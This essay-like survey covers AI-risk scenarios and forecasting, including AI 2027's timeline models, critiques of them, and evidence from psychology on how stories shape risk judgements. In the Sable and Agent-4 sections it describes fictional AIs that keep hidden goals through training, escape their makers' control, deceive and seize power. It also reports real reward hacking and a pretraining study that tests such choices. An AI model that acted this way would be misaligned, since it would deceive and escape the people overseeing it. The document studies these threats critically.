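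A story can move faster than its author expects events to move, even if every step in it is the most likely one. Suppose AI has to pass through three stages, and each takes 6 months with 50% probability, 12 months with 30% and 24 months with 20%. An author who picks the most likely length for each stage will have the story finish in 18 months. But the chance of finishing that soon is only one in eight, and the average is about 34 months. Because delays can be very long but no stage can take less than zero time, a writer who works forward this way will tend to set dates too early.

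Lifland defended the scenario's detail in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said a vague statement is more likely to be true, but that a specific one is worth working through even if it is unlikely.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed technical criticism came in June 2025 from titotal, the physicist who had objected to Yudkowsky's falling apple. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal examined the code used to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. One of the forecast's two methods extended a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The length of a task is the time it takes a skilled person.

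In some runs of the model, the horizon doubles at a steady rate. In others, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *D* months, then *n* doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds 10*D*. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months.

| Doublings needed | At a steady rate | If each takes 10% less time |
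|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| 30 | 135 months | 43 months |

Making the starting horizon about a million times shorter adds twenty doublings. At a steady rate, these would delay the superhuman coder by seven and a half years, but on the faster curve they delay it by only 14 months. titotal objected that a forecast supposedly based on what AI can do today should depend much more on those abilities.

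The forecasters argued that the horizon must eventually rise faster than any steady doubling, because an AI that can match people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has started or that 10% is the right figure.

titotal also noticed that a curve the authors had published alongside METR's data didn't come from their model. They later confirmed the mistake and replaced the graph. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and changes to the forecast in July 2025 moved its median about a year and a half later. He had never fully trusted the model, whose median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, and had set his own at 2030 to allow for mistakes nobody had found. By August 2026 he thought that 2030 looked closer to right.

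In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group described time horizons as a method with "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what horizon a fully automated coder would have. The group now gives the most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. In a simple version of this method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2, the doubling time was five months, and full automation would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

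The new method also depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Based on a METR study, Kokotajlo thought it could be as low as 1.04, in which case the simple calculation would give nearly four years. Employees at Anthropic, an AI company, estimated it at about 4 on average, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

### Ahead or behind?

The authors had filled their scenario with numbers so they could check it later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the measurable trends had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 the group put the figure at 70 to 90%.

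| In the scenario or its forecasts | In reality |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| Rivals are 3 to 9 months behind | 0 to 2 months, among the top US companies |
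| China merges its AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |

The 65% pace is an average of very different results. On the programming test, models gained only 2.5 of the 13 expected points, while revenue grew slightly faster than expected. Time horizons grew at 104% of the predicted pace on the corrected curve, but only 66% on the faulty one that titotal had questioned. The score for how much AI speeds up software research was much lower than the others. One of the forecasters explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the initial speed-up, rather than of how fast it was growing.

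More recent evidence is mixed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* projects that fully automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 if AI kept progressing at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates are later than March 2027, when the scenario has the superhuman coder arrive, even though full automation is a slightly easier milestone. The forecast behind *AI 2027* also implied that AIs would reach time horizons of about three working weeks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, but its authors warned that horizons would get harder to measure as AIs became more capable.

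On another measure, AI progress is ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and the scenario dates it to August 2027.

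This is a big change to base on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and the lower end would remove most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and hadn't worked out why their model had been wrong. But they tried several simpler methods, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Even with no further acceleration, extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives a date by the end of 2027.

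Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for fully automated coding had just moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but swings of more than a year within a few months suggest that nobody should rely much on the latest date.

### Why write down something that won't happen?

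A long scenario is almost certainly wrong somewhere, because the probability that all its steps happen is the product of their probabilities, each given the steps before it (the conjunction rule). If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. *AI 2027* has hundreds of steps, and few of them are that likely.

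But a scenario can be useful if most of it is right. If the ten steps are independent, nine will come true on average, and there is a 93% chance that at least eight will. A company or government that prepared for all ten would have wasted little effort.

In a plot, by contrast, later events depend on earlier ones. If China never steals Agent-2, the story of how America retaliates is no use. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right if the steps before it were, and one error makes the rest irrelevant. On average, it will get only 5.9 steps right before it ends or goes wrong. Readers should therefore rely more on the beginning of *AI 2027* than on its end, as the paper advises. It describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, and says that progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than depicted.

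Detail also makes mistakes easier to find. Nobody could have caught the error in the graph if the forecast had been only that AI would improve quickly. Readers can also check the claim that OpenBrain's planned training run of 10²⁸ operations is "a thousand times" GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵, and find that it is about 500 times. That slip doesn't matter to the plot. Kokotajlo's mistake about video games was more instructive, because it showed that he had left out the computation needed to process video. A vaguer prediction of "more capable assistants" would have been right, but it wouldn't have revealed the omission.

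Writing a story can also raise questions the author hadn't considered. Kokotajlo told Collier that he didn't think to ask how chatbots would come to describe their own feelings until he reached that part of his 2021 story. He guessed that companies would first train chatbots to deny having feelings, and that users would get tired of the denials. The guess was roughly right, although he now thinks he expected too much from market forces.

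In 2021, Kokotajlo challenged anyone who thought less of his judgement because of the story's errors to produce an equally detailed story they had written that same year. This is a fair way to compare forecasters, since someone who predicts little will make few mistakes. But critics can show that a step in a forecast is wrong without writing a rival story, and titotal found the problem with the curve without offering another date.

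The good marks so far are also little evidence for the disputed part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well at predicting 2025. It contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, who expects transformative AI to take decades. The two can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about how much those scores reveal, so a correct prediction they share doesn't favor either view.

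### Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take nearly the opposite approach to detail in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. They argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence with today's methods will cause human extinction, and the middle of the book tells a story about how this could happen.

A company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable, which has a long-term memory and doesn't reason in English. Galvanic runs it overnight on a huge number of chips to work on famous mathematical problems. That night Sable realises that it wants things its makers never intended, and it shapes its own training so that it will keep wanting them. After Galvanic releases it to customers, Sable copies itself to computers outside the company's control, gets money, and persuades or pays people to work for it.

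Sable still needs people, because they run the power stations and make the chips. It has someone build a virus that causes cancer. Humanity needs AI to find treatments and robots to replace the sick, so it gives Sable more computing power and more factories. Eventually Sable makes itself far more intelligent and no longer needs people. Everyone dies as its machines take over the Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer this plot as one of many possible illustrations and don't expect events to follow it. They say that the ending is easier to predict than the events leading to it. By Vinge's Principle, someone playing chess against the best computer can predict that they will lose, even though they can't predict its moves.

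The comparison is a reply to critics who find one step implausible, such as the virus. If there are 20 separate routes to extinction and each has a 3% chance, the total is 60%, and ruling out one still leaves 57%. But the routes are not separate if they all depend on the same assumption. Every version of Sable's story depends on an AI having a goal incompatible with human survival and keeping it throughout training. If the chance of that is 10%, the total can't exceed 10%, however many routes there are. A story about Sable's escape doesn't help readers estimate that chance. People know from thousands of games that chess computers win, but nobody has observed a superintelligence.

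### Unfalsifiable stories

Two months after the book came out, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu replied to it in *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* (November 2025). Barnett had earlier estimated the danger from alien messages. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a financial interest in the dispute, although this doesn't affect whether their argument is right.

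Some critics complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables, analogies and an invented catastrophe instead of the evidence a scientific case would need. They also argue that the theory makes no prediction that anyone could test before it is too late. Today's models mostly do what people ask, which looks like evidence that training works. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a weak AI would behave well in any case, or that a model's good behaviour is little evidence of what it would want if it were much more capable. If bad behaviour supports the theory and good behaviour doesn't count against it, then observing behaviour can't test it.

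One reply is that some true warnings can't be tested in advance. An engineer may know that a bridge will fall under a load it has never carried. But the engineer has tested the steel and seen other bridges fall, so this reply works only if something similar can be tested in AI. A second reply is that the opposite claim has the same problem, because nobody can show before superintelligence exists that it will be safe. That is a good reason not to assume safety, but it doesn't justify the near-certainty in the book's title.

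Yudkowsky and Soares can also point to milder predictions that have come true. They expect training to give AIs drives that nobody intended, and models have cheated on their tasks to get better scores. *AI 2027* mentions a case in which OpenAI's researchers caught a model partly because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. But people who think such faults are easy to fix also expected some of them. The two sides disagree about whether the faults will disappear as training improves, and a falling rate of bad behaviour doesn't settle that. In the story, when Agent-3 starts lying less often, its makers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

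A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* similarly complained that the forecasters can grade revenue and test scores strictly, but that nobody can grade their claims about alignment until something goes badly wrong.

The charge is more damaging to Sable's story than to *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors dated some of the steps that lead to disaster. They expect companies to find it worthwhile to let models think in unreadable numbers by April 2027. If the AIs that automate research still reason in mostly honest English instead, they say, people will notice bad goals much more easily, and they would tell a more optimistic story.

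## What studies show about stories and judgements of risk

By the conjunction rule, every event that Kokotajlo and his co-authors added to *AI 2027* made the whole scenario less likely to come true. Experiments from the early 1980s suggest that the added events may have made it seem more likely to readers.

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group's estimate should have been no higher than the first's, but it was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman found smaller effects when they asked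 about oil and when they asked 245 Canadian students about floods, and published the results in 1983.

| Event alone | Estimate | Event with a cause attached | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
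| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood | 3.1% |

The extra detail has the most effect when it helps explain the event. In another experiment, 58% of students thought it more probable that a man picked at random was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to different men, only 29% made the mistake. Motives work the same way. Students read about a secretive businessman under investigation and ranked four possible findings. On average, they ranked "he killed one of his employees" as less likely than "he killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", although he could have killed the employee for many other reasons.

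### When a detail is news

Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* uses the Istanbul result to warn about futurists who add details to their predictions. He points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

Some of the essay's readers thought this was unfair to the forecasters. Perhaps those who read about Poland learned of a route to the suspension that the others hadn't considered. If so, 0.47% was the better-informed estimate, and the other group's 0.14% was too low. One reader gave the example of a number so long that a computer would take years to find its factors. A person asked whether it has a factor that begins with 2 can only guess, but if they are then shown a particular factor that does, they can check it in seconds and be nearly certain. It is right for them to become more confident in both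 claims after hearing the detailed one, even though it is only one way for the vaguer one to be true.

The objection would explain how two groups of sensible people could disagree. It is less convincing about Poland, which was under martial law in July 1982 after two years of worry about a Soviet invasion. Professional forecasters had surely heard of the possibility, though it may not have come to mind when they answered. The objection also can't explain the heart attack result, because the same students saw both statements.

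Another suggestion is that people hear "A and B" as "B, if A happens". Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking some students what share of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and the average answer was 59%. Students who had made the error estimated that 45% of all the men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack, so they were not simply answering the question about men over 55.

The error is fairly easy to reduce. When students estimated percentages, 65% gave the combination a higher figure than heart attacks alone. This fell to 31% when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% when they thought about the number of men out of 100. A reader of *AI 2027* could do the same by imagining 100 futures in which a company builds something like Agent-4, then estimating in how many the AI has the wrong goals, and in how many of those it also pursues them without being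 stopped.

Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible. They objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities, because scenarios favour a plan's success through a series of likely steps over its failure in any of many unlikely ways. This can lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk from AI, since a story about an AI takeover and a company's plan for keeping an AI under control both leave out most of the ways the takeover or the plan could fail.

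### Canada breaks up in several ways

Writing many scenarios instead of one causes a different problem. The political scientist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* recounts that he divided the experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many small ones. Foxes forecast better. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount probability theory required, while hedgehogs revised theirs by only 19%.

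Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 1, as they should. He then split the outcomes into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendum results, economic downturns and acrimony. The probabilities now added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes. Foxes are good at seeing how something could happen, and here that made their estimates worse. Adjusting the numbers to add up to 1 didn't restore the foxes' lead in accuracy over the hedgehogs.

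The adjustment fails, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a break-up and 80% to Canada staying together. The forecaster is then asked about four kinds of break-up, finds each fairly believable, and gives each 10%. With the 80% for staying together, the total is now 120%. Dividing everything by 1.2 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 33%. It rose because the forecaster considered more stories about a break-up, not because the forecaster learned anything new about Canada.

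Something similar could happen to people who read a lot of fiction about AI. Someone who has read about Clippy, Agent-4 and Sable knows three detailed ways for AI to kill everyone, but may have only a vague idea of how things could go well. Reading more hopeful stories might balance this, but the reader's estimate of the risk would then depend on how many stories of each kind people had written.

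A later experiment, which Tetlock helped to run, had results more favourable to scenarios. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, 45 minutes of training in probability, or no training. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). These are the average scores for forecasts from the first week of each question, in the tournament's first year.

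| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Working alone, but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Working in teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Over the whole year, scenario training beat no training but did less well than probability training. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures, but it also warned them against predicting too much change and giving probabilities that add up to more than 1. Its result therefore shows that thinking in scenarios can help people who know about these errors. The probability course made more use of reference classes, which are records of how often similar things have happened before. These are hard to find for superintelligence.

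### An hour at Harvard

All these experiments used short descriptions of ordinary political or medical events. Researchers have only recently started to measure how accounts of an AI catastrophe affect people, and few of their studies test a story by itself.

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event when asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

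People chose their answers from seven wide ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because the median could only move from one range to another. The effect was greatest among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, though two people are too few to show a trend.

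The study had no control group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. People who come to a talk with that title are unusual, as their answers beforehand show. For comparison, AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5% to a similar question, though it didn't ask them to assume that companies would be unimpeded. The audience might also have felt pressure to give higher numbers, even in an anonymous poll. Because they also heard an argument, a discussion and a persuasive speaker, the study can't show what effect the book's story about Sable would have had on its own.

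Newcomers' confidence also rose, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the general rise in confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs rather than becoming more confused. But a fluent account can also raise confidence by making a hard question feel easy, as the detail about an invasion of Poland probably did for the Istanbul forecasters.

### Closer is not more probable

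Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. They were much more concerned about the immediate risks than about the existential ones, and reading about catastrophe didn't change that. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but they don't rule out competition for money or for a government's time, which are more limited than the concern people can express in a survey.

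Stories of extinction may also do little to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children mobilised them most. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unrelated to their own lives. They say *AI 2027* got press attention but feels unrealistic to the public, who have no intuitive sense of the growth it describes.

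Their explanations have to account for *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They answer that many viewers then remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, so the film showed them something close to their own experience. This is plausible, but they came up with it after the fact, and the message test measured which themes mobilise people, not why they do.

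Trippenbach and colleagues recommend telling people about harms that have already happened, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They acknowledge that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and so may overestimate how often such deaths occur. They want to use this tendency to get AI onto the political agenda. That may work, but it would make people more concerned without making their estimates more accurate.

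*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes another way to make a distant risk feel personal. Participants write a story about how a policy might affect their own lives, and an AI suggests details that they can accept or reject. The method made the risks feel closer, but in one study, about science funding, 13% of the responses describing a failure mentioned focusing on a personal predicament instead of the policy. A story could also become less credible if the writer took it in a direction that didn't fit an earlier detail. This is consistent with the heart attack example, where a detail added plausibility only if it belonged to the same man.

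Feeling close to an event is different from thinking it likely, and none of this research shows that readers' judgements of risk become more accurate. An arts and humanities researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid pictures in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

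### Guessing how the novel ends

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has suggested that stories might predict events more directly, because the future that would make the best story may be more likely than people assume. To see what this implied for the rationalists, the writer described a novel to three groups on the chat service Discord and asked them how it would end. The novel's heroes, the Thinkers, believe they can predict the future unusually well. They foresee that people will build a hyper-intelligent machine without human morality, and decide to build a moral one first, though they don't yet know how.

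The most common answer was that the Thinkers would build the machine that destroys everyone. A member of the group for Wikipedia editors called this the cliché ending. Someone in a group for fans of a video game preferred a version in which the machine falls in love with one of the Thinkers.

The post quotes about eight people, who answered in chats where they could read each other's replies. A much larger poll would still have shown only what people expect of novels, and anyone who knows *Frankenstein* expects the creation to turn on its creator. The writer labelled the whole post as speculation. A commenter proposed a better test, in which people would try to guess what happened to disguised versions of ambitious groups from history, such as the founders of the United States. The writer liked the idea and suspected the method would predict badly in most areas.

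### Four reasons to distrust fiction

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) gives four reasons why fiction is a poor guide to AI. Authors have to entertain to earn a living. They are under pressure to give an AI a body, usually a robot's, although much of AI consists of invisible algorithms and networks. Some groups are underrepresented among the writers of popular stories. And critics and audiences rarely hold authors accountable for misleading them about the future.

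Avin was writing about fiction in general, including Hollywood films. Most rationalist writers publish free online for readers who know the subject, so some of his reasons apply to them more than others.

Rationalist writers want people to finish their stories, which is why Alexander rewrote *AI 2027*, but they don't need to sell tickets and feel little pressure to give AI a body. Clippy and Agent-4 are programs that spread through computers. Several of the other stories, however, put humans, aliens or Superman in the AI's place, which can mislead readers about the AI's motives much as a robot misleads them about its shape.

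The most serious problem is probably that the writers belong to a few overlapping communities, read the same essays and borrow from one another, as L did from Christiano. If they all overlook something, it will be missing even from a dozen of their stories. L himself noticed one such gap, the shortage of stories about slow failures.

These writers are held to account much more than Hollywood is. Readers checked the physics of Yudkowsky's apple and the code behind *AI 2027*, and graded Kokotajlo's predictions year by year. But readers can only grade a story that makes claims with dates, and commenters are less likely to question assumptions they share with the author.

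Avin doesn't think experts who write non-fiction predict well either. He blames their biases, their partial perspectives, and trends that change direction. He prefers methods that bring together people from different fields. He considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising, provided they are realistic and use data. His survey led to Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI.

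One advantage of a role-play over a story is that someone else plays the rival and may refuse, whereas Alexander writes both sides of the negotiation in *The Demiurge's Older Brother*. Players can also repeat the game and get a different history. If China's leaders steal the American model in 20 games out of 25, that suggests the theft makes sense to people trying to win. It doesn't mean the theft has an 80% chance of happening, because the organisers wrote the rules and the players may all think alike. Avin claims only that such methods reduce surprises and give people a common language, and says no tool can reliably predict the future of AI.

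### Is the research fiction too?

Some scholars in the humanities think the problem extends beyond the stories to the research on existential risk. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that this research mixes philosophy with science fiction, serves the interests of the technology industry and presents guesses as findings. He accepts that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but not valid forecasts. Yudkowsky said nearly the same in 2007, though he and Grba disagree about whether Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's non-fiction is any better.

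Grba complains that Bostrom describes how a superintelligence might take over the world without explaining how it would come to exist. He also sees no reason why a program with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. But the usual argument is that a program could seek control as a means, because control helps with almost any goal. The complaint about origins was fairer in 2014, when Bostrom's book came out, than it is now. *AI 2027* gives a detailed account of the steps, and AI has advanced faster than many people expected. Kestin and Soares note that it could win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had predicted.

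Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the term "sociotechnical fictions" for imagination protected by the authority of science. People don't recognise these as fiction, and their promises lie too far in the future to check, which keeps investors interested. A story like Gwern's is openly fiction, but its links to real papers lend it some of that authority. *AI 2027* fits the description less well, since its writers gave dates and then published their errors.

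Schuster and Woods (2021) make a philosophical version of the criticism in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They find it strange that researchers on existential risk never discuss the word "existential". For philosophers such as Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, existence means the life of someone who has a body, depends on other people and will die. Schuster and Woods argue that reducing existential risk makes sense only when people confront actual suffering, such as that caused by racism or economic oppression. They add that caring for one another has helped people survive recent catastrophes, and they see no duty to put the technological improvement of humanity first.

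The history of a word can't show whether a danger is real, and an AI that killed everyone would end all the relationships Schuster and Woods want to protect. But they have identified something that expected-value calculations leave out. Fiction can supply it, as L does with his starving man who is rich on paper. Gwern's blank chapters omit it too, because they give the reader nobody to care about.

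The critics also tell stories about AI. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare texts by Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and DAIR, an institute that studies AI's present harms. They argue that all three camps treat the future as largely fixed, which narrows the policies people consider. One text per camp is a small sample, and the argument doesn't fit MIRI or DAIR. MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly control the development of superintelligence, and DAIR wants communities to refuse harmful systems, so both assume that people can change the future.

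*Big bang, low bar* gives the best reply to the charge of speculation, in response to journalists who had dismissed AI's existential risk as "purely hypothetical". As its title suggests, the bar for taking a danger seriously should be lower when the potential harm is greater. Every catastrophe that hasn't happened yet is hypothetical, including the next pandemic. To dismiss one, a critic has to argue that it is too improbable to matter, and its resemblance to science fiction doesn't show that.

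The Istanbul experiment shows a problem with a low threshold, though. Suppose a government prepares for any catastrophe with more than a 0.3% chance. The forecasters' estimate for a break in relations was 0.14%, below the threshold, but it rose to 0.47%, above the threshold, when the scenario included an invasion of Poland. When a decision depends on very small probabilities, one vivid detail can change it. So the critics are right to be suspicious of detailed scenarios from people who also argue for a low threshold, even if that argument is sound.

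### When AI reads the stories

In Gwern's story, HQU reads about an evil AI called Clippy and begins to act like it. Researchers worry that something similar could happen with real language models, and they call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If a model's training text is full of AIs that lie and seize power, the model may learn that this is how an AI behaves.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a small language model with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most material about AI removed, along with material about villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*. The other two learned from ordinary text plus many artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One version's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them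 behaving well. The documents included science fiction, film plots, and imitation news articles, lectures and research papers.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two possible answers. In one, based on a passage about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the model. Some dilemmas came from articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents described situations like these. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

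| Training text | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI material filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected these models, but the evidence that text about hostile AIs makes a model behave worse is weaker than the evidence that text about good ones makes it behave better. Adding text about AIs behaving badly raised harmful choices by six percentage points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook ones. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% could partly reflect confusion rather than a preference for harm. Filtering had a larger effect, but the filter removed news and safety research as well as novels, so this result can't show how much of the effect came from fiction.

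However, Tice and colleagues found the opposite after post-training, the later stage in which companies teach a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs then made *fewer* harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that exposure to many examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to teach a model to avoid it. In some further versions, though, hostile documents did cause a lasting increase in harmful choices.

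The good examples still helped after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of the first stage of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. The models with good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

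These results give writers little reason to avoid writing about dangerous AI. The added documents came to more than five billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly six thousand novels as long as HPMOR, so one more story would make almost no difference. Even in many of the good examples, the AI considers the harmful option and explains why it won't take it. A company called Hyperstition supplied hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs, which the researchers used in some experiments.

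It is less clear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run for most versions, and choosing between two written answers is much easier than behaving well through a long task. Their good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow harmful thing starts to behave badly in general. The experiments included no reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and which leading companies now use for long periods.
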